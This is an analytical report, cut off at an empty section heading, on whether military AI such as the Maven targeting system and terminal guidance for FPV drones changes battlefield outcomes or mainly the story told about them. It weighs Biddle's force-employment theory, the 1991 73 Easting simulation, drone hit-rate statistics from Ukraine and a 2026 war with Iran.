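# Does military AI change battlefield outcomes, or mostly the story told about them?

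## What does AI do in war, and what counts as a changed outcome?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once took human eyes or judgement, such as picking out a tank in a photograph, steering a drone onto it or drafting a plan of attack. Most of it learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use it in combat. People disagree about how much it changes the results, and the 2026 war against Iran illustrates why.

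The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). Their planners had help from the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, which Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, put the pace at ten times what was possible before Maven. The conflict was still undecided nine months later, when ABC News' *Iran live updates* (7 December 2026) described stalled peace talks, an American blockade of Iran's ports, Iranian claims to control the Strait of Hormuz, and strikes by both sides.

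The two facts are compatible because the first is a count of attacks and the second describes the state of a war. Many things can reduce a military advantage before it affects the war as a whole.

### The kill chain

Militaries call the steps of an attack the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Finding means detecting something that might be worth attacking, through a satellite image, a drone's camera, a radar or an intercepted call. Fixing means turning more sensors on it to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit. Staff then track it, and if they lose it they may have to go back to fixing or even finding. In the "target" step, they decide what effect they want, match a weapon to it, estimate the harm to civilians, check the law of war and the list of forbidden targets,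 and get approval. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest step. Engaging means giving the order and firing. Assessing means looking at the result and deciding whether to attack again.

All of this can be done quickly without AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez 2017) describes an attack in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. a report placed Saddam Hussein in one of the city's neighbourhoods, at 2:48 commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had hit. A one-hour kill chain is therefore not evidence of AI, or of success, since American soldiers captured Saddam alive that December.

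### Where AI enters

Computer vision, software that recognises objects in images and video, is used mostly in the find and fix steps. It addresses a shortage of people to look at the images. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. The models draw a box around whatever resembles a known type of object, and a human analyst accepts or rejects the label. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, on practice in one US Army corps, lists missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships among the types. The same method works on sound. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognises drones and cruise missiles by their noise and usually puts them on a shared map within 12 seconds, with 1.6% false alarms, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future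 Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

How well these models work depends on how well they suit the conditions. Soldiers told Probasco (*Building the Tech Coalition*, 2024) that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed, and that they had to go back to its developers to improve it.

Terminal guidance belongs to the engage step. FPV (first-person-view) drones, which are small, cheap attack drones whose pilots see through an onboard camera, do much of the killing in Ukraine. Radio jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target and a small module on the drone, often a chip with its own camera, keeps the drone on course even if the link fails. Ukrainian developers told CSIS that target recognition works from about one kilometre away in combat and two in ideal conditions. Those ranges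 don't show whether terminal guidance makes drones hit more often, and the available figures on hit rates come largely from people who make or use the modules.

Data fusion and ranking cover the steps from fix to target. Software that does this is called a decision-support system. It gathers data and proposes targets or plans, and a person decides. Maven is the best-known case. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user picks a detected object on the map, and an algorithm proposes available aircraft or guns, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped to identify the top-priority targets in that war and choose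 weapons for them. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI turns hours or days of work into seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). DefenseScoop pointed out that he did not name the systems.

Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions and write, are the newest addition. Inside Maven they let staff query documents in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. The model in Maven when the war with Iran began was Anthropic's Claude, which US forces reportedly used in the campaign. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over Claude's terms of use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months, according to CSIS. Much of what is public about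 these functions comes from Palantir's own demonstrations and documents, which are better evidence of what Palantir sells than of how a headquarters uses it.

### What is not AI

Many striking events in recent wars involved little or no AI. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first operation of its kind, and people steered the machines by remote control. Ukraine built about 2 million drones that year, and its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features, which is half of one percent. That share is two years old, but it is a reason not to count every drone strike as an AI strike.

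Satellite navigation, digital maps and fast data links aren't AI in this sense either. A satellite-guided bomb can hit a building very accurately without recognising anything, because it only flies to a set of coordinates. Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared map, shows enemy positions on the phones and tablets of commanders and ordinary soldiers. AI supplies some of the markers, but the map would be valuable even if people had typed in every one.

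Maven is harder to classify because it bundles all of this into one product. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. Fixing that mostly takes common data formats and a single screen. CSET studied ammunition supply and air planning and similarly concluded that the main obstacle to useful AI there is access to data, much of which is in PowerPoint slides and individual units' spreadsheets. However, a single unnamed official at the Pentagon's mapping agency estimated that computer vision sped up targeting tenfold and language models a further fivefold.

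Whether AI changed an outcome depends on what would have happened in the same fighting without it. The fair comparison is the same army with the same sensors, network and weapons, but without the learned models. Public claims seldom make this comparison. The best-known figure for Maven comes from Probasco: in exercises, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Even if the figure is accurate, it compares software of the 2020s with offices of 2003, and an exercise with a war. The labour saving is impressive, but the comparison can't show how much of it is due to AI, or what the extra output would do to an enemy.

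### Four levels of outcome

In this report, a battlefield outcome means a result of fighting at one of four levels. The U.S. Air Force uses three (tactical, operational and strategic), but the tactical level is split in two here because so much of the evidence on drones concerns single shots.

| Level | What it covers | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | One weapon or crew against one target | Hit rate: the share of weapons launched that strike the intended target |
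| Battle | The fight for one place, over hours or weeks | Loss-exchange ratio: one side's losses divided by the other's |
| Campaign | Linked battles over months | Ground gained per casualty |
| War | The whole conflict | Political aims met |

Each measure can mislead. Suppose crews launch 100 drones, jamming brings down 40 on the way, and 30 of the remaining 60 hit. The hit rate is 30% if every launch counts and 50% if only the drones that arrived do. It also depends on what counts as a hit. CSIS found that Ukrainian forces using autonomous navigation expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular point of the target. A loss-exchange ratio needs honest figures from both sides, but armies tend to hide their own losses and inflate the enemy's.

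Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* gives campaign-level figures for Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, calculated that Russia lost 53 soldiers, killed or wounded, for each square kilometre it took in autumn 2024. The broadcaster Radio Svoboda put the figure at 85 for 2025 and 290 for 2026, using loss estimates from Ukraine's General Staff, which is a party to the war. Almost all of the latest jump comes from Russia taking less ground. Its monthly losses held roughly steady while its monthly gains fell from 445 square kilometres in December 2025 to 27 in July 2026, and the ratio rises steeply as gains approach zero. The campaign clearly changed, and many observers credit drones, but a Ukrainian drone operator in the same report blamed a collapse in the training of Russian recruits.

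The outcome of a war can be judged against the aims the government stated. On 2 March Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, said the aims in Iran were to destroy its offensive missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to make sure it never has nuclear weapons. By 6 April CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed more than 13,000 targets struck. The U.S. Air Force would call that a measure of performance, a tally of what its own side did. A measure of effectiveness would be an effect on the enemy, such as a weapons factory that can't deliver for 48 hours. By late August the war had become a costly stalemate, according to Daily Sabah's *6 months into Iran war, costly stalemate looks most likely endgame* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. Shuker and Milburn had gone further in July, arguing in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (2026) that Iran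 was dictating the terms of the peace.

### Why a gain at one level can stop there

AI can speed up one step of a kill chain much more than it speeds up the whole chain. If a chain takes 60 minutes, 30 of them spent finding and confirming the target, and AI does that part ten times faster, the chain still takes 33 minutes, which is less than twice as fast. If the guns have no shells left, the chain isn't any faster in practice.

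Enemy soldiers who learn that a certain drone rarely misses will move at night, scatter, hide their vehicles or put out decoys, so a hit rate only measures how well the drone worked against the enemy's tactics at the time. CSIS notes that Ukrainian recognition models need constant new data for this reason.

A military can hit its targets accurately and still choose the wrong ones. The U.S. Air Force warns its staff against "blind target servicing", in which the daily work of striking targets continues without any strategy behind it. Its example of a misleading measure is Iraq's generating capacity in the 1991 Gulf War. American aircraft had already cut off the country's electricity by hitting a few key points in the grid, but measured capacity still looked high. Partly for that reason, the air campaign went on to destroy many power plants. This hampered civilian recovery after the war, and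 faster targeting would have led to the same mistake sooner.

Finally, wars end when governments decide to end them. The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but the state kept fighting.

A gain at one level can also produce a gain at the next, sometimes a larger one. An army short of soldiers that needs two drones for a job instead of eight can cover more of the front with the crews it has. Showing that this happens takes evidence at each level, and a good hit rate isn't enough.

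### Narrative effect

In this report, AI "changes narratives" when a claim about it affects budgets, sales, morale or deterrence without a matching change in the fighting. These effects are real. For example, a government might stay out of a war because it believes a rival's AI is unbeatable.

Officials can claim success well before events support it. On the fifth day of the Iran war, Hegseth announced that America was "winning decisively", in a briefing reproduced in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Nearly six months later, Scripps News' *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) described a conflict with no way out in sight, despite President Trump's repeated assertions of victory. Companies also have reasons to make such claims. Palantir markets its Gotham software as an "AI-powered kill chain", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google,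 argues that Ukraine has produced one of history's largest revolutions in warfare and founded a company that supplies AI drones there, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to seek independent evidence.

Here too, it is hard to tell whether the story told about the war led to more funding. On 9 March, ten days into the war, the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent budget programme, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system. But the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had already passed $1 billion in May 2025, before the war, and the system had more than 20,000 users by then.

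AI can also change both the fighting and the story told about it. Maven may well let a small staff do the work of a very large one, but its admirers may still be wrong to infer that it wins wars.

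## Do weapons or the way armies use them decide battles?

Some people think better weapons win battles, so an army with a big enough technical lead can expect a quick victory with few losses. Others think tactics and training matter more, because a well-handled army can avoid most of the damage a new weapon could do. Much of the current disagreement about drones and targeting software repeats a 1990s argument about guided bombs and thermal sights, which led to an unusually careful test.

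### Biddle's theory

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, has made the best-known case for tactics. His book *Military Power* (2004) is about force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its weapons. Weapons have become deadlier since about 1900, but by 1914 firepower already made it suicidal to move large numbers of troops across open ground. In his view, later weapons have mostly increased the distance at which such movement is suicidal.

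By 1918 armies had found a way to cope with modern firepower, which Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover to stop bullets and concealment to avoid being seen. They spread out so that one shell can't kill many of them. Some fire to keep the enemy's heads down (suppression) while others move in small groups whose leaders make their own decisions. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses (combined arms). On a larger scale, a defender places its positions in depth, one behind another, and holds some forces in reserve. An attacker thins out most of its front to concentrate its forces on a narrow part of it.

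This explains why the same weapon can affect two armies very differently. If a gun's range grows from one kilometre to five, soldiers who walk upright towards it are under fire for five times as long. But if its crew needs 30 seconds to spot, aim at and hit a soldier, those who dash from ditch to ditch, in view for ten seconds at a time, are hard to hit at either range. On Biddle's theory, a new technology should therefore badly hurt armies that expose themselves and do much less to armies that don't, so its main effect is to widen the gap between them.

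The example also shows how the theory could fail. A machine that cut the 30 seconds to five would catch the dashing soldiers too, which is roughly what makers of AI targeting tools promise. Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) argued that advances in sensors already called for some reassessment of Biddle's account. Whether software can find people who are hiding properly is a factual question that the theory can't settle in advance.

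### Re-fighting a tank battle

Biddle's most careful test, a study of the 1991 Gulf War, came before the book. In that war, an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost about 240 dead. That is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in the 1967 war. Every published forecast of coalition losses had been too high by at least a factor of three. Many analysts concluded that surveillance and precision weapons had begun a "revolution in military affairs", a change that transforms how armies fight and makes older methods obsolete.

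Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argued that better technology and better soldiers together explained the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War. US Marines in 1960s-era tanks, without the thermal sights or advanced armour of the Army's M1A1, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units nearly always lost to a well-practised mock enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s. Better equipment therefore couldn't be the whole explanation. Better soldiers couldn't be either, since earlier armies with a similar advantage in skill had suffered far heavier losses. Biddle argued that each increased the effect of the other, because new technology let skilled attackers punish mistakes much more severely than before.

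He tested this on the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses reconstructed what each vehicle had done, minute by minute, in a computer simulation. Analysts could then change one feature of the battle and rerun the simulation.

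Biddle concentrated on two Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand showed the Americans where the tanks were and gave no protection, because American shells went straight through it. Iraqi observation posts also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. Some simulation runs corrected these mistakes, and others took away the Americans' thermal sights or their control of the air. In one run, the only change was that the Americans arrived in a straggling formation.

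| Run | Change from the real battle | Simulated US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 2 |
| A | Iraqis dig in properly and get warning | Almost 50 |
| B | Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| C | Iraqis get warning | About 2 |
| D | Iraqis get warning; US has no thermal sights | 39 |
| E | US has no thermal sights | 16 |
| F | US has neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| G | US formation arrives strung out | More than 25 |

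Correcting one Iraqi mistake made almost no difference. When both were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30, although the Americans kept all their technology.

The thermal sight let American gunners see Iraqi tanks through the sandstorm from much further away than the Iraqis could see them, but only if the Iraqi tanks were above ground. In run A, the Iraqi tanks sit below the surface and rise to fire only when their own crews spot an American, which in a sandstorm happens at short range, so the sight's longer range gives the Americans no advantage. Control of the air also mattered indirectly. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to shelter away from their vehicles, so many tanks were empty when the ground attack surprised them, though with a little warning the crews could have climbed back in.

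In run F the Iraqis make both their mistakes and the Americans lose only their technology, yet American losses still rise twentyfold. The technology was therefore essential to the result. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of *Military Power*, goes too far in describing the article as showing that the gap in skill was the main cause of the victory. None of the runs sets an attacker without the new technology against a defender who makes no mistakes, so the simulation can't show how much the technology helped against a skilled enemy. Biddle needs that case for his wider claim that new weapons change little between well-matched armies.

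The simulation also sets a very high standard for a skilled enemy. In a later reply to critics, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) explained that it assumes American-quality troops unless the analyst adds an error. The Iraqis in run A are in effect American crews in Iraqi tanks. Few armies are that good, so on Biddle's own account a technical lead could matter a great deal against many real opponents.

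### Would either have been enough?

Daryl Press, a political scientist, objected in 1997 that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough to produce the rout. As evidence for skill, he cited the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al-Batin, where the Iraqis couldn't stop American M1 tanks even at short range. He considered the M1's armour nearly invulnerable.

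Biddle answered that Burqan was unrepresentative, because the Marines there were defending or striking Iraqis on the move, whereas most of the coalition's ground combat consisted of attacks on prepared positions. Such attacks normally cause the attacker heavy losses, and skilled defenders with ordinary weapons have often repelled them while losing almost nothing themselves. At Wadi al-Batin, the Iraqis fought at close range but were unskilled. At least 76 of their T-72s, firing from stationary positions at targets in plain view, scored between four and 11 hits between them. They still destroyed four M1s, because the tank's side and rear armour is much thinner than its front. A skilled enemy would have aimed for the sides. In the Second World War, 70 percent of German gun hits on American Sherman tanks struck the side or rear.

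Biddle has the stronger argument about these two battles, but he and Press were partly explaining different things. Press wanted to know why the coalition won so easily, while Biddle wanted to know why it lost so few people and argued that a one-sided victory alone would have surprised nobody. Quite possibly, either advantage was enough to win, but only the two together could keep deaths below one in 3,000. The same distinction matters for AI because a tool might greatly reduce the winner's losses without affecting who wins.

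Press later argued in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" to defeat Iraq. So even the critic who thought American technology was enough meant tanks, not the bombing that had done most to convince the public of a revolution.

### Tanks and shells in Ukraine

Biddle applied his theory to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs that he condensed for Military Times. Many people saw Ukraine's wrecked tanks as proof that drones and guided weapons had made the tank obsolete. Biddle compared these tank losses with those of earlier wars.

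| Force | Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those held at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, each | First year and a half of the war | More than 50% |
| Germany | 1943 | 113% |
| Germany | 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 80% |
| Britain, Operation Goodwood | Three days, July 1944 | More than a third of its armour on the continent |
| Britain, Battle of Amiens | Four days, 1918 | 98% |

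Few people in 1918 or 1943 thought the tank was finished, so heavy losses can't be enough to show that it is finished now.

A published letter objected that about 80 percent of the Amiens losses were mechanical failures. That is a fair point, because breakdowns don't show how deadly the enemy's guns were. If the letter is right, enemy action caused losses of about 20 percent, which is still a lot for four days. The objection doesn't apply to the figures for 1943 and 1944.

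The comparison has other problems. An army could lose more than 100 percent of its starting tanks only because factories kept sending new ones, so high production made a higher loss rate possible. The measure also leaves out how the tanks were used. If commanders keep their tanks well behind the front for fear of drones, few are lost and the loss rate looks good, even though the tanks no longer serve their purpose.

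In his second comparison, Biddle calculated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred shells, using Ukraine's own estimate of Russian casualties and assuming that artillery caused 85 percent of them. The figure was about three in the Second World War and about two in the First. He read this as a steady rise of around 0.05 casualties per hundred shells a year, with no sudden jump from using drones to spot targets. Ukraine has an incentive to overstate Russian casualties, but if it did, the true rise is smaller and Biddle's case is stronger.

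Biddle's calculation has held up less well, because it ends in August 2023. In December 2025, Justin Bronk wrote in *America's Drone Delusion* that small drones caused up to 70 percent of casualties in some parts of the front, so artillery can't be causing 85 percent there. The calculation describes a war in which drones mostly found targets for artillery, and it would have to be redone for a war in which drones do much of the killing themselves.

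A comparison within the same war is more persuasive. Ukraine broke through Russian lines around Kharkiv in 2022 but failed to do so in its offensive the next summer. In the 2024 essay *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, Biddle argued that the difference lay in how the Russians defended. In 2022 their positions around Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson were shallow, badly prepared or poorly supplied, or the troops in them were unwilling to fight. By late spring 2023 they had built the deep, prepared defences that attackers have struggled to break for more than a century. Both sides' weapons also changed, so this isn't a controlled test, but the Russians became harder to beat by using methods that armies already knew in 1918.

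### Adaptation and its price

This happens because armies adapt. In June 2022 the United States gave Ukraine HIMARS launchers, which fire rockets guided by satellite navigation. By the time Biddle wrote in 2023, the Russians were routinely jamming the signals, and the rockets had become much less accurate. He thinks changes in behaviour, particularly spreading out and hiding, matter more than such technical fixes. The military historian Trevor Dupuy and his associates found a long historical relationship between the lethality of weapons, the dispersion of troops and casualty rates, with armies spreading out as weapons became deadlier.

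Several writers extend this argument to drones, including Calcara and co-authors in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (International Security, 2022). In *UAS Not RMA* (unmanned aerial systems, not a revolution in military affairs), an essay for the US Army War College, Mandle gives three reasons for calling drones an evolution rather than a revolution: they haven't changed the outcome of wars, countermeasures are eroding their early advantage, and they still need people to control them. He notes that Russia soon built up its own drone arsenal, and that Ukraine still ran short of soldiers while able to make some four million drones a year. He makes an exception for full autonomy, because he thinks swarms that don't need a radio link or a pilot for each drone could be too fast for any defence that depends on people.

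Mandle's evidence dates from around the end of 2024, and some of it is out of date. He reports that FPV drones accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of destroyed vehicles, often after mines or missiles had already stopped them. But vehicle losses are a poor measure of drones' effect on a front where they are now used to hunt individual soldiers. He also cites analysts who expected peace terms in 2025, but the war was still going on in December 2026.

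Salinas and LeVay went further in War on the Rocks in February 2026, revising some of their earlier views. They argue that drones may look dominant today because the armies facing them manoeuvre badly. They draw on the historian Jeremy Black's idea that cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman institutions that trained good infantry had collapsed. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (2026) instead attributes drones' apparent dominance to geography and time. Defenders can fill a front with drones if it stays in one place for years, but they couldn't cover every road an enemy might take in a war of movement.

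Cause and effect are hard to separate in both arguments. Drones may be effective in Ukraine because the front is static, but the front may also be static because drones kill anyone who gathers to attack. Armies have adapted by spreading out. According to the Hoover Institution, fewer than 200 soldiers typically hold a square kilometre of the active front, with 10 to 30 infantry on the line itself. Spreading troops this thinly protects them but makes it harder for them to take a town. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College's press, describes how attackers now have to disperse, gather quickly to seize an objective, and disperse again before the enemy can strike.

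Biddle's argument about Ukraine is weakest where he judges new weapons by whether they kill more. He finds that they kill only somewhat more, but a weapon could leave the casualty rate about the same and still change a campaign if armies could survive it only by giving up attacking. He can reply that the defences of 1917 also stopped attacks, without drones. That shows a stalemate can happen without drones, but drones may still contribute to the one in Ukraine.

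### The case for a revolution

People who believe in a revolution can also accept that armies adapt. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argues that accurate weapons are now cheap enough to use in huge numbers, and he calls such weapons "precise mass." For decades, only rich countries could afford accurate weapons in quantity. Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (March 2026) describes what happened when Iran used precise mass against the United States and its partners.

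Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as a $35,000 drone. Even the Coyote, a cheap interceptor, costs $125,000 a shot. By 2 March, two days after the war began, the United Arab Emirates reported that Iran had aimed 689 drones and 182 missiles at it. Lockheed Martin built only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that defenders can often shoot down as much as 80 percent of a drone barrage, but at that rate a barrage of a thousand drones would still score 200 hits. Russia says it aims to build up to a thousand of its own version of the Shahed every day.

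The price comparison is a little unfair, because a defender who fires a $4 million missile is paying to protect the drone's target, which may be a radar worth far more. The argument about numbers is stronger, because a country that runs out of interceptors can't defend the radar, however much it is willing to spend. Defenders can adapt by building cheap interceptors of their own. Ukraine offered to supply some within a week of the war's start, but it had learned how to make and use them over years under attack.

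Precise mass and the modern system also apply to partly different targets. Infantry can hide in a cellar and tanks in a wood, but Biddle's tactics offer little protection to an oil terminal, a large radar or a power station, which can't hide. The two theories conflict on the front line, where armies use cheap drones against single soldiers. Dispersion used to protect a lone soldier partly because he wasn't worth an expensive guided weapon, and cheap drones remove that protection.

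But almost none of this depends on AI. Shahed drones mostly fly to fixed coordinates. Horowitz and Kahn call Ukraine and Iran the first artificial intelligence wars and list AI among the things that make precise mass possible, but their figures are about cheap airframes and production lines. Even if precise mass is transforming war, AI may be a minor part of the change.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts with the same war in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). In 39 days under American bombing, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and kept its government in power. Scharre concludes that America's technological edge is shrinking, because drones and AI, unlike stealth and precision bombs, won't give it a lead over its rivals. A sceptic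 could cite the same facts as evidence against the idea that AI wins wars, since the side with more AI failed to get what it wanted. Scharre would answer that the technology matters because both sides can get it.

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues in a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper that the trends in Ukraine together meet the criteria for a revolution in military affairs, which he defines as a structural shift in warfare. He criticises Western arms makers who dismiss Ukraine's drones, such as the head of Rheinmetall, for favouring expensive programmes. Eric Schmidt also sees a revolution in Ukraine, but he founded a drone company and has a commercial interest in drones.

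In *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, a podcast from the end of October, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2026) were still discussing what counts as a military revolution and whether one is happening. Specialists disagree partly over how to define the term. If a revolution means that soldiers on the front have to live and move differently, Ukraine has had one. Biddle instead looks for a break in the long-term trend of results, and he didn't find one in the data up to 2023.

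### When armies can't absorb the technology

On a middle view, new technology can change war a great deal, but only for armies that reorganise around it. The Carnegie paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines eight bottlenecks to that diffusion, with autonomous drones as the test case. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian forces and the defence industry.

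He finds that American military AI is mostly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools made American airstrikes on Iran much faster and more numerous, but in his judgement they brought no strategic success and didn't change how America fights. Drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots. He attributes the slow pace of change to habits formed over decades of American superiority, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base. Mass-producing drones would require substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes don't exist yet. To get the full benefit, the military would also have to redesign its doctrine, units, training and supply.

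A major war would clear away many of these obstacles, since governments at risk of defeat spend money and waive rules. Steckler doubts this would happen in time, because factories take a while to build and money can't solve some technical problems. He would also modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them, because soldiers won't rely on tools they don't trust.

Other authors find the same obstacle. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, calls the American gap in military AI institutional rather than technological, and argues that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards choices that make their forces more lethal. Jacquelyn Schneider's *How to Lose the Drone War* (2025) reports that Ukraine was using about 200,000 drones a month, while the US Army's planned small attack drone would cost between $70,000 and $170,000 each. She thinks building more drones wouldn't be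 enough.

Steckler and Biddle both hold that weapons don't work by themselves, but they differ on how dangerous it is to fall behind in technology. Biddle thinks an army with good basic skills can get by with older weapons, and he warned in 1996 against cutting training to pay for modernisation. Steckler thinks a skilled army that fails to absorb AI could enter its next major war unprepared. American training would therefore help make up for slow adoption of AI if Biddle is right, but not if Steckler is.

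### What each view implies about AI

The three views lead to different expectations about what AI will do in combat.

| Observation | If force employment decides | If AI is a revolution | If absorption decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI weapons against a careless enemy | Large gains | Large gains | Large gains for armies that have reorganised |
| AI weapons against a skilled, dispersed enemy | Small gains | Large gains | Large gains for armies that have reorganised |
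| The same weapons a year later | Gains shrink as the enemy adapts | Gains last, because hiding no longer works | Gains grow as the user learns |
| Two armies with the same software | The better-trained one does better, as before | Both improve, and old differences in training matter less | Results differ with how far each has changed its units and doctrine |

An impressive debut is consistent with every theory in the table, so a new weapon's first weeks say little about which is right. How it performs against a skilled enemy and over time is much more informative. If AI-guided drones kept their hit rate for a year against experienced troops who knew about them and were trying to hide, that would be strong evidence against Biddle's theory. If the rate fell back towards that of ordinary drones, AI guidance would look like another round of measure and countermeasure rather than a revolution.

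A thermal sight makes a good gunner better, but AI that steers a drone or drafts a plan may do part of the skilled work itself, which Biddle's work on the Gulf War didn't have to consider. In the 1991 simulation, technology widened the gap between good and bad armies. AI could narrow it, if it helps a pilot with two weeks of training more than a veteran. Comparing how much new and experienced crews gain from AI would show whether it does, which matters a lot to countries that rely on better-trained soldiers to make up for small numbers.

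Each camp can also explain away evidence against its view. If an AI weapon succeeds, a follower of Biddle can say that the enemy was careless. If it fails, someone who believes in absorption can say that the army hadn't fully adopted it, and a believer in the revolution can say that the next version will work. Biddle's study of 73 Easting partly avoided this problem because the sand piles and missing warnings could be observed on the battlefield, independently of the result. A fair test of AI would have to record, before counting hits, how well the enemy hid and how thoroughly the army using it had retrained.

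## Does onboard AI make drones hit more often?

Terminal guidance should be the easiest military use of AI to judge, because a drone either hits its target or misses. Comparing hit rates with and without the software would give most of the answer. Ukrainian crews fly enough drones to make that comparison, but the public figures come mainly from interviews, manufacturers and each side's claims about the other. These figures are good evidence that terminal guidance helps, particularly against jamming, but much weaker evidence for the most quoted estimate, that it raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

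### Why FPV drones miss

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 in a Ukrainian FPV drone team in the Donbas and kept statistics. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives enough detail to work out what happened to most of the drones that took off.

| What happened | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| The drone hit its intended target and exploded | 43% |
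| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| It hit the target but the warhead failed | About 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming, without warning, brought it down | About 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered with it | At least 3% |
| Everything else, such as crashes and dead batteries | About 10% |

The last row is simply what remains if the other categories don't overlap.

The radio link can fail even without jamming. The pilot may be up to 10 kilometres away, and as the drone descends, hills and buildings block the signal. Pilots sometimes deal with this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping it stays on course, which is not a reliable way to hit something as small as a doorway. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, according to CSIS. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.

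FPV drones are also hard to fly. They began as racing toys, and they can't really hover or fly slowly. Ukraine's basic pilot course takes about five weeks, but most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job. Even experienced ones flew into trees and power lines.

Many missions never start. Fog, rain, snow and wind keep FPVs on the ground, few can see at night, and about a quarter of the drones had a fault that prevented take-off. When Jajcay included the missions his team had to turn down, the success rate fell from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent.

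### What the software can fix

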